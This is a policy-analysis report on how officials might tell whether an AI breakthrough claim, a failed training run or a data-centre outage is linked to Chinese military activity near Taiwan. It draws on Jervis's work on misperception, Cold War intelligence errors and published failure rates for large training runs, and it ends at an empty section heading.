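# How to read an AI breakthrough, training failure or data-centre outage that coincides with Chinese military exercises near Taiwan

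## The problem: two ambiguous events in one week

An unexplained event in artificial intelligence (AI) and a Chinese military exercise near Taiwan could fall in the same week. Each is hard to interpret alone. If they coincide, officials will have to work out whether they face one crisis, two separate crises, or a technical fault and a routine exercise. Other governments will be guessing about the same events.

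In this report, an AI event is a laboratory's claim of a breakthrough, an unexplained failure in the computation that produces a large AI model, or an outage at a data centre used for AI. The military activity is that of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. The PLA operates near Taiwan so often that an AI event can coincide with its activity by chance. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly tally of Taiwanese defence ministry figures, recorded 294 PLA flights across 29 of November's 30 days, though Beijing announced no named exercise.

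There is no known full case of such a coincidence causing a crisis, and the evidence covers only parts of the problem. Historians have studied how governments misread each other's armies, engineers have recorded why computers and power supplies fail, and research institutes such as RAND have run exercises in which people play out an AI crisis. The links between these parts rest on reasoning alone, so they deserve less confidence than the best-supported parts.

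### Training runs, data centres and national power

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a developer produces a large AI model. It requires specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. A leading project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 cost $34,000, so 100,000 of them would have cost $3.4 billion. At about 1,000 watts each, they would draw about 100 megawatts, not counting the power needed for cooling.

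That appetite for electricity is the reason for AI data centres, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes as "just a group of buildings stuffed with computers". Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts thirteen large American sites that together held about 15% of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide as of late 2025, or a little over 1% each on average. That count is based on satellite images and public permits, which a foreign intelligence service can also use. But an analyst can learn very little from pictures of a building about why a training run inside it has stopped.

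Governments care because many officials expect AI to determine who is powerful. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and the difference affects decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a 2024 call by a commission of the US Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials fear a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whichever state reaches a given capability first. States that feared such a lead in the past have sometimes launched a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Writers on AI already discuss cyberattacks on rival projects and strikes on their data centres.

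It is unclear how many leaders believe this. Rendall and his co-authors think policymakers may well dismiss talk of vastly superhuman AI as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely, and they see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to build it. Both countries also have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles. Two governments can look at the same laboratory and reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead.

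### Taiwan and its chip plants

Taiwan has its own elected government, but the People's Republic of China claims the island as part of its territory. *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), a white paper from China's Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, calls peaceful reunification the first choice but refuses to renounce force, which it describes as a last resort against separatists or outside interference. President Xi Jinping repeated on 12 November 2026 that complete reunification "must be realized", as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi calls for carrying forward Sun Yat-sen's legacy in national rejuvenation drive* (2026). He also offered talks to people in Taiwan if they accept the one-China principle as the starting point. This declared policy is consistent with both ten quiet years and a blockade next month, so it does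 little to explain why a particular fleet appears on a particular day.

Taiwan matters to AI because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and makes most of them on the island. According to *All-In on AI*, by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to a Stanford University report covered by the Taipei Times (2026), but TSMC makes the overwhelming majority of the best chips for them. China has a partial alternative in Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC. Huawei builds its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

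So a link between trouble in AI and trouble near Taiwan will always seem plausible, which is why an adviser should be wary of assuming one. The dispute over Taiwan is much older than its chip industry. The US National Security Strategy of December 2025, as quoted by DefenseScoop, attributes Taiwan's importance partly to semiconductors but mostly to its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert on China, criticises most AI forecasts for assuming that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. It argues there is a decent chance that one starts for other reasons, before leaders on either side take AGI seriously. The post concedes that its argument weakens the sooner one expects AGI, but the argument still shows that the two events can have separate causes.

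### Three ways of being wrong

Misperception is a wrong belief about what another state has done, can do or intends. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) also included mistakes about the consequences of an action and about how others will react to it. He found that governments have gone to war after overestimating an opponent's hostility and after underestimating it. He also argued that war can come when both sides see each other accurately, so clearing up a misunderstanding does not guarantee peace.

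*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) distinguishes misreading what others do from misreading what they intend. An unexplained outage makes a third error possible, misjudging who, if anyone, was responsible, because the culprit may be unknown or may not exist. Jervis's historical cases illustrate all three errors.

On 27 November 1941 officials in Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action". They meant an attack from outside, but Short, whose command regarded sabotage as the main danger, thought they meant sabotage. The same error in an AI event would mean mistaking a burnt-out transformer for an attack, or the reverse.

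**Attribution** means establishing who or what caused an event, and with what confidence. In the late 1880s, Germany and the United States were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and so grew more suspicious of the other. The modern equivalent might be a hacker acting without instructions from any ministry, or a ship's captain who goes further than the plan allowed.

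Governments can misread what another state intends. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck was planning further aggression, though his main aim by then was to keep what Germany had. His manoeuvres to preserve peace looked much like his earlier preparations for war, and people interpreted them in that light. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The British and French leaders who tried to appease Hitler completely misread his intentions.

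Jervis thought that decision-makers generally fit new information to what they already expect, especially when it is ambiguous. He also thought they tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some officials regard suspicion as their job and partly because assuming the worst feels safe. He did not tell them to correct for this, because a government may reasonably decide that an unnecessary arms race would be less harmful than trusting a state that turns out to be an enemy. A suspicious reading of an event can therefore be a sensible precaution even when it is a poor estimate of the truth, and it helps if an adviser tells the minister whether a reading is meant as a precaution or as an estimate.

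### A fictional week

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it.

- **Monday.** About 100 Chinese naval and coast guard ships deploy near Taiwan. Beijing has announced no exercise.
- **Tuesday.** An American laboratory's largest training run fails, and the site where it was running loses power. Nobody outside the company knows which came first.
- **Wednesday.** A Chinese laboratory claims to have a model that speeds up its own AI research. No outsider has tested it.

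Monday's events are based on a recent case. In early November 2026, China massed more than 100 vessels in the region without announcing it, according to a Taiwanese security official quoted in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The events of Tuesday and Wednesday are invented. Wednesday's claim matters because a model that improves AI research could help to build a better model, which could help to build the next. If that loop ran fast enough, a small lead might become a large one before a rival could respond.

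By Friday all three governments have decisions to make. Waiting is also a decision, and the others will notice it.

| Capital | Decisions due by Friday |
| --- | --- |
| Washington | Whether to send more ships and aircraft towards Taiwan; whether to say in public that the outage may be sabotage; whether to put other large AI sites on alert; whether to treat the Chinese claim as true when setting policy on chips and laboratories |
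| Beijing | Whether to call the deployment an exercise and give an end date; whether to deny any part in the outage before someone makes the accusation; how much evidence to let the laboratory publish; whether to guard Chinese data centres against a reprisal |
| Taipei | Whether to call up reserves; what to tell the public and the chip companies; whether to ask the United States for visible support |

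Each government's choice becomes evidence for the other two. Suppose the United States sends an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan on Thursday because of Monday's ships. Officials in Beijing who spent Wednesday discussing their laboratory's announcement may conclude that the carrier is a response to the announcement. Jervis expected such misunderstandings whenever sender and receiver have different worries in mind. He added that people who have worked hard on a decision tend to think its meaning will be obvious to others.

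Three explanations for the outage (an accident, Chinese sabotage, sabotage by somebody else), three for the ships (an exercise, a show of pressure, preparation for an attack) and two for the laboratory's claim (true or not) make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible combinations. In only one of them, China has sabotaged the American site, is preparing to attack and has a real breakthrough. That combination is the most frightening and the easiest to tell as a single plot, but neither property makes it more probable. The combinations are far from equally likely, so its probability is not one in eighteen either. Estimating how likely they are requires evidence about each event separately.

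### Four questions, in order

1. What happened in AI?
2. What is the military activity?
3. Are the two linked?
4. What should the government do first?

The AI question comes first because its answer may make many of the other questions irrelevant. If a faulty transformer cut the power and that made the training run fail, Tuesday's failure had no culprit and there is no motive to argue about. If the Chinese laboratory's claim is empty, the balance of power has not changed since Sunday, though other governments may believe for a while that it has.

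Analysts need evidence about the ships themselves to judge what the ships are doing. An exercise can look much like mobilization, which means preparing forces, reserves, transport and supplies for actual war. News from an American data centre provides very little evidence about whether the PLA is moving fuel and blood supplies to the coast. An analyst who uses Tuesday's data-centre news to interpret Monday's exercise, and then cites that interpretation as a reason to suspect sabotage on Tuesday, has counted the same suspicion twice.

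Most people will want to start with how the two events are linked, and an early theory about that can be hard to give up. Jervis drew on experiments in which psychologists showed playing cards with reversed colours to people. Some mistook the odd cards for normal ones, and once a wrong guess had received a little confirmation, hardly anything would change it. Someone who starts the week with the theory that China planned both events will find a little confirmation by Wednesday evening. The possible explanations also have different implications. One government may have planned both events, taken advantage of the other government's accident, or had nothing to do with either event.

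The choice of a first step comes last in the reasoning, but officials must make it on Friday, when they will probably still lack firm answers to the first three questions. They need a step that they can defend under several of the eighteen combinations, including the ones they consider unlikely.

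## Checking a claimed AI breakthrough

On Wednesday of the example week, a Chinese laboratory claims to have a model that speeds up its own AI research. An adviser can check four things: what exactly the laboratory claims, who can test it, how soon they can test it, and what it would change militarily and when. Nobody can work out the military effect before establishing exactly what is claimed, yet most people start with that last check, which is where the alarm comes from.

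### What exactly is the claim?

Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what Washington would do if a company announced that its forthcoming model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. This hypothetical announcement is clearer than most real ones because it gives a number and a standard of comparison. It still leaves out what the model costs to run, whether the company owns enough chips to run a million copies, and when the model will be released.

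The claim that AI "speeds up AI research" is vague. Suppose that coding takes half of a research team's time and that AI makes coding ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time and is about 1.8 times faster. The laboratory could truthfully announce "ten times" or "1.8 times". If its researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to finish experiments, the real gain could be smaller than either.

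### Claims that outsiders can check within days

The easiest claims to check are mathematical proofs written for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version for the Lean proof checker existed the next day, and OpenAI published both versions on 26 October. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, also with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4.

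Anyone with a computer can run such a file. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement and that the file assumes nothing extra, but this requires reading only a page or two, not the whole proof. A rival government can therefore know within days that the theorem is true. It learns far less about the model that found it, including how many attempts failed or how much computing they used. The military value may also be small. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a better method could make training cheaper if it is faster at the sizes that chips actually handle, but the exponent alone is not enough to determine that.

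Released models are nearly as easy to check. Some laboratories publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run their own tests on it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, used independent test scores to calculate that the best model with published weights on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures compare only released models, so they give no direct information about what either country has in its laboratories.

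People can also draw wrong conclusions from a released model about things they can't check by testing it, such as what it cost to develop. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights, and outsiders soon confirmed that it came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Commentators combined this with a figure of about $5.6 million for the computing used to train the underlying model, which came from DeepSeek's paper on that model. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Many people concluded that China had caught up for almost nothing, and that American spending on chips and American controls on chip exports were both pointless.

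That reading was wrong about the cost. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, as DeepSeek's paper had stated, and left out earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the model was roughly what the existing trend of falling costs predicted, though he runs a competitor and favours export controls. By that summer Nvidia's shares had passed their old peak. The model was about as good as DeepSeek had claimed, which others could check by running it, but they could not check its cost that way.

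### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model, so they depend on whatever its owner publishes. In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually informative set of numbers. Large language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly they do this on text they have not seen:

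loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measure the same thing.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared yardstick for safety standards and admitted that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) then fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a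 year before that month and about 17% a year after it.

That could have ordinary explanations, though a foreign analyst might take it as proof that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the test text comes from the company's own code.

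A similar argument arose over Anthropic, whose models began improving about twice as fast on a general capability index in late 2025. Some people credited AI agents that help write the code. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when such agents were too weak to explain it. Both companies may have had a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining.

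Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when releasing Anthropic's figures. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 the reverse happened, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but broader measures of capability did not. On 5 December METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A rival can therefore be unsure how strong a laboratory's models are and why they are improving, even when the laboratory publishes honest numbers.

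### Secret results: the cryptography week of December 2026

AI results in cryptography can directly affect the security of state secrets. Governments rely on encryption and also record one another's encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so breaking a cipher could expose old messages as well as new ones. Reading those messages would not require a new weapon or a trained army unit.

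On Monday 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, warned that different discoveries, which AI companies had disclosed privately, posed a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies stated that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not identify the encryption at risk in either statement.

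People filled the gap with guesses, and some feared that banks would be defenceless within days or weeks, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Many readers must have struggled to keep Monday's published attack apart from the secret findings. Tangermann's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026), went well beyond anything the NSA had announced. In China, the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), known in English as The Paper, reported both official statements and put the milder one in its headline. By Saturday afternoon bitcoin, which relies on encryption, was near $43,200, more than 25% below Tuesday's close, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

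Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to reassure people on Saturday with a joint statement, which said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them to the government, and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. But a weakness that criminals cannot afford to exploit may still be useful to a state. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks about this had been going on since the summer. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,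 2026).

An official in Beijing who read all this would have good reason to ask whether the Americans had spent the summer reading Chinese messages. No public evidence confirms this or rules it out. Washington also had reason to worry. In a report published that Monday, researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) said the report highlighted China's abilities.

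A successful attack on a cipher is unusually easy to prove. Someone who could break RSA, a widely used cipher, could factor one of the large numbers that cryptographers have published as challenges. Anyone could quickly confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, without learning the method. But publishing the factors would also alert every target to change ciphers, so a state that wanted to read other people's messages would keep them secret.

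### Why laboratories and states bluff or keep quiet

A laboratory that overstates a result may attract investors, staff and government money. A state may overstate one to deter a rival or make it waste resources. Both also have reasons to understate what they have. A laboratory may want to avoid regulation and theft, and a state may want its rival to relax. Code-breakers hide their results altogether. Britain kept its wartime reading of the German Enigma cipher secret until the 1970s.

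A successful bluff makes a rival spend more, and an exposed one makes it doubt the next true announcement. Secrecy is worse, because once a government knows that the most valuable results stay hidden, it can no longer be reassured by a lack of announcements. VandeHei reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Chinese analysts who judge American AI by the models on sale may therefore be underestimating it, and if they know about the practice, they have to guess by how much.

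The United States overestimated Soviet missiles for about four years. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes found few missile sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the fear persisted. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was in fact ahead, and Khrushchev's bluff had helped Washington justify a build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind.

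In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a shield might dare to strike first. Soviet scientists advised that decoys and other cheap countermeasures could defeat it, and in 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that beam weapons needed a decade or more of research before anyone could decide whether they would work. Despite the Soviet scientists' advice, the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 broke down because Mikhail Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to the laboratory. Moscow had had good technical advice for some time before he dropped that condition the next year for a treaty on shorter-range missiles.

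The US General Accounting Office found in 1994 that the army had planned to deceive Soviet observers in early tests of a missile interceptor by blowing up the target after a near miss, so that it looked like a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work, and the army dropped the plan before the successful test of 1984. A staged demonstration of an AI model would be cheaper and harder to detect.

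### Is the ambiguous period the dangerous one?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much of the danger comes from this kind of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that most of it does. Kreps starts from Jervis's security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states cannot tell defence from attack, they assume the worst. AI makes this worse because its progress is hidden in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Kreps reasons that a longer period before AGI gives governments more chances to miscalculate, so moving through it quickly would be safer, provided that each side can see things like the other's test results and the scale of its computing. Kreps also expects that AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival will interpret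 their actions.

Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. The safety policies of the three leading AI companies allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage and Kreps also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, there isn't much of a long ambiguous period left to shorten.

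Other contributors raise further problems for Kreps's remedy. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real state. That suggests ambiguity could outlast the arrival of AGI, because a rival would still have to decide whether to believe the announcement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so proper checks would require access to the secrets states most want to protect. Their argument suggests that even the moderate transparency Kreps assumes would be hard to get. James Fearon is more reassuring. He doubts that AGI could let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces, which limits what even a large lead could achieve, though that will not calm a leader who believes otherwise.

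Kreps seems right that uncertainty makes miscalculation likely, and the missile gap is a good example. But it also suggests that ending uncertainty suddenly can be dangerous. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for a weakness that everyone could now see. A laboratory or country whose bluff has just failed may likewise be more dangerous for a while.

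### Dismissing a real advance

Sceptics can be wrong too. On 20 September 1949, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August, and American aircraft had already collected debris from the explosion, but the forecast did not reflect this evidence.

In late 2024, headlines said that scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power, was dead. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, which seemed to support the headlines, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that the headlines were partly right about OpenAI. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

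But the models became far more capable in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Then pretraining began to improve again, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the figures as evidence against a plateau. Anyone who mistook a stall in one part of training for a stall in AI as a whole would have been wrong in 2025 and even more wrong in 2026.

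### Grading Wednesday's claim

The Chinese laboratory's announcement could mean something modest or something drastic, and an adviser should grade the two separately.

| Check | Modest: staff get more done with AI | Drastic: each model quickly builds a better one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it likely? | Almost certainly true, since AI laboratories already use AI to write code | Unlikely on present evidence |
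| Who can test it? | The laboratory; outsiders only if they can run the model | The laboratory; outsiders see only its later models |
| How soon? | Days if it releases the model | Probably months |
| Military effect by Friday | None | Almost certainly none, but possibly serious within weeks |

How far the announcement should raise the adviser's estimate depends on the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. As an invented example, suppose that before Wednesday the adviser gave the drastic reading a 2% chance, and that a laboratory with such a model would announce it 40% of the time, while one without it would make the same claim 10% of the time. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 8%. But if Beijing would order a laboratory with a real breakthrough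 to keep quiet, so that it too announced only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 2%. The adviser therefore has to form a view about secrecy before deciding how much weight to give an announcement.

Even a small probability deserves attention, because the drastic case could develop fast. If the laboratory is three months behind the best American models and starts progressing twice as fast as its rivals, it gains a month on them every month and catches up in three. At ten times their speed, it would catch up in about ten days. Both estimates assume that the Americans do not speed up as well and that the laboratory has enough chips, which US export controls make less likely. Catching up would not immediately produce a military advantage. Mitre told the senators that using AI militarily requires enough computing power, the right networks and operators who have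 had time to experiment with it. Cyberattacks and code-breaking could come sooner.

On Wednesday evening, the adviser can report that the laboratory probably has a useful research tool, that the chance of a self-accelerating one is below 10%, and that neither changes the balance of forces around Taiwan this week. A polished video should hardly affect the estimated chance of a self-accelerating tool. That estimate should rise if the laboratory lets outsiders give the model a research problem whose solution nobody has published, and the model solves it. It should rise further if the laboratory then releases two or three clearly better models in quick succession.

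## Diagnosing a failed training run or a data-centre outage

On Tuesday of the example week, an American laboratory's training run fails and the site loses power. Engineers at large laboratories restart failed runs every day, but they seldom see a whole site lose power. An adviser should know the **base rate** of each event, or how often it ordinarily happens, before asking who might have wanted it.

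### Why training runs stop

A large training run divides one calculation among thousands of servers, which typically hold eight AI chips each. In most systems, every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Engineers or software then replace the faulty server and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

The best-known figures come from Meta, which reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused 78% of those stops, and automatic recovery kept the run working more than 90% of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

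*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Assuming eight chips to a server, the whole job was interrupted about nine times a day, or roughly every two and a half hours. On the same assumption, the 2024 run had about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, so the servers had become more reliable, but the newer job was twice as large.

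For a run on 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites another estimate of about 30 minutes, and simply scaling up Meta's failure rate on 32,000 chips would give about 50. These estimates imply about 30 to 80 failures a day, so a run of that size should be expected to fail during any military exercise.

A run that stays stopped is much more unusual. In Meta's experiments with about 100,000 chips, restarting took up to ten minutes. If the laboratory's run is still down after several hours, these base rates no longer apply, and none of the papers gives a rate for stops that last a day.

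Engineers with full access can nearly always identify which part failed. Meta sorted 678 interruptions of the 32,000-chip job by cause and labelled only seven "unknown". The chips' memory accounted for 155 and software bugs for 48. A security service would also want to know why the part failed, which these labels don't show.

The same symptom can have quite different causes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of training at the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It reports about 38,000 failures with a clear error message and about 6,000 without one. In one month, 26 of the largest jobs froze. Faulty infrastructure caused 21 of those freezes, and the engineers' own code caused five. Another common symptom was a program trying to use memory it wasn't allowed to use. The engineers' code caused most of these cases, 41 out of 62.

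ByteDance does not always look for the exact cause of a training failure. Wan and colleagues built their system to remove a whole group of suspect machines at once, because leaving thousands of chips idle while someone finds the faulty one costs more. A failure may go unexplained because nobody had a commercial reason to explain it. A laboratory's statement that it doesn't know what happened is therefore very weak evidence of sabotage.

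### Corrupted numbers and jumps in the loss

Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number and reports no error, can look much stranger than a dead chip. The chips share their results after each step, so one bad number can spread through the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six such interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

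Meta's 32,000-chip job had 37 interruptions from corruption and related numerical errors. Engineers eventually traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, a faulty server made 32 neighbouring values, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly jump by more than ten million. A security officer could easily have mistaken such a precise change for tampering.

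Corruption often shows up as a sudden jump in the loss, the model's prediction error. But the loss can also jump when the machines are working properly. Google's researchers saw this about 20 times while training their largest PaLM model in 2022. Each time, they went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the jump did not return. When they fed the suspect batches to the model at a different stage of training, the loss did not jump. They concluded that the jumps happened only when the model was in a particular state and received particular data.

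Faults that come and go are the hardest to distinguish from sabotage, because investigators can't reproduce them. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind an intermittent calculation error. *Mycroft* (2025) describes other failures that halt training without any obvious alert, and Wan and colleagues note that a frozen job may write nothing to its logs for 30 or 60 minutes. The recorded time of a failure can therefore be up to an hour late, which matters when an analyst needs to know whether the run or the power failed first.

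### When a whole site goes dark

Data centres lose service far less often than training runs stop. In the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey of operators, just over half reported an outage in the previous three years, or roughly one every four years for a typical operator. If the thirteen large American AI sites that Epoch AI tracks failed at that rate, they would have about three outages a year between them. This estimate is rough because many operators in the survey run several sites, which makes the true rate per site lower, while AI sites are new and use unusually large amounts of power, which may make it higher. Power trouble was the most common cause of serious outages in the survey.

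A data centre's problems often start outside the building. On 10 July 2024 a protective device failed on a power line in northern Virginia and caused a series of voltage dips. Equipment at about 60 data centres switched to backup power, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. A single equipment failure had caused what might look like a coordinated attack.

A training run that crashes could also, in principle, disrupt the electrical equipment that feeds it. Meta's Llama 3 paper reported that the data centre's power use could change instantly by tens of megawatts when all the chips paused or restarted together. A single accident could therefore explain both failures, even if the run stopped just before the power went out.

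A software fault can take down a service while the power stays on. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, disrupted websites and apps around the world for about 15 hours. The slower of two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses had installed an out-of-date plan. The other copy then deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed the address of a widely used database. Amazon pointed to the address system after about two hours and published a detailed explanation within days.

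*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. The Amazon outage fits that description well, since each copy of the program was working as intended.

Fires are easier to see, though they can destroy the evidence. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out. The government first said that 647 systems were down and later corrected the figure to 709, because the full list had been in the same data centre. Police took about two months to conclude that the workers had not properly cut off the power before starting.

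After a large blackout, officials may discount an attack long before they can explain the accident. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. That afternoon, the Spanish prime minister said he was not ruling out any hypothesis, but the grid operator soon preliminarily ruled out a cyberattack, Carbon Brief reported. A government report in June found no sign of a cyberattack. A European expert panel did not publish its first factual report until October. The report described a cascade of excessive voltage.

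### Insiders, intruders and drones

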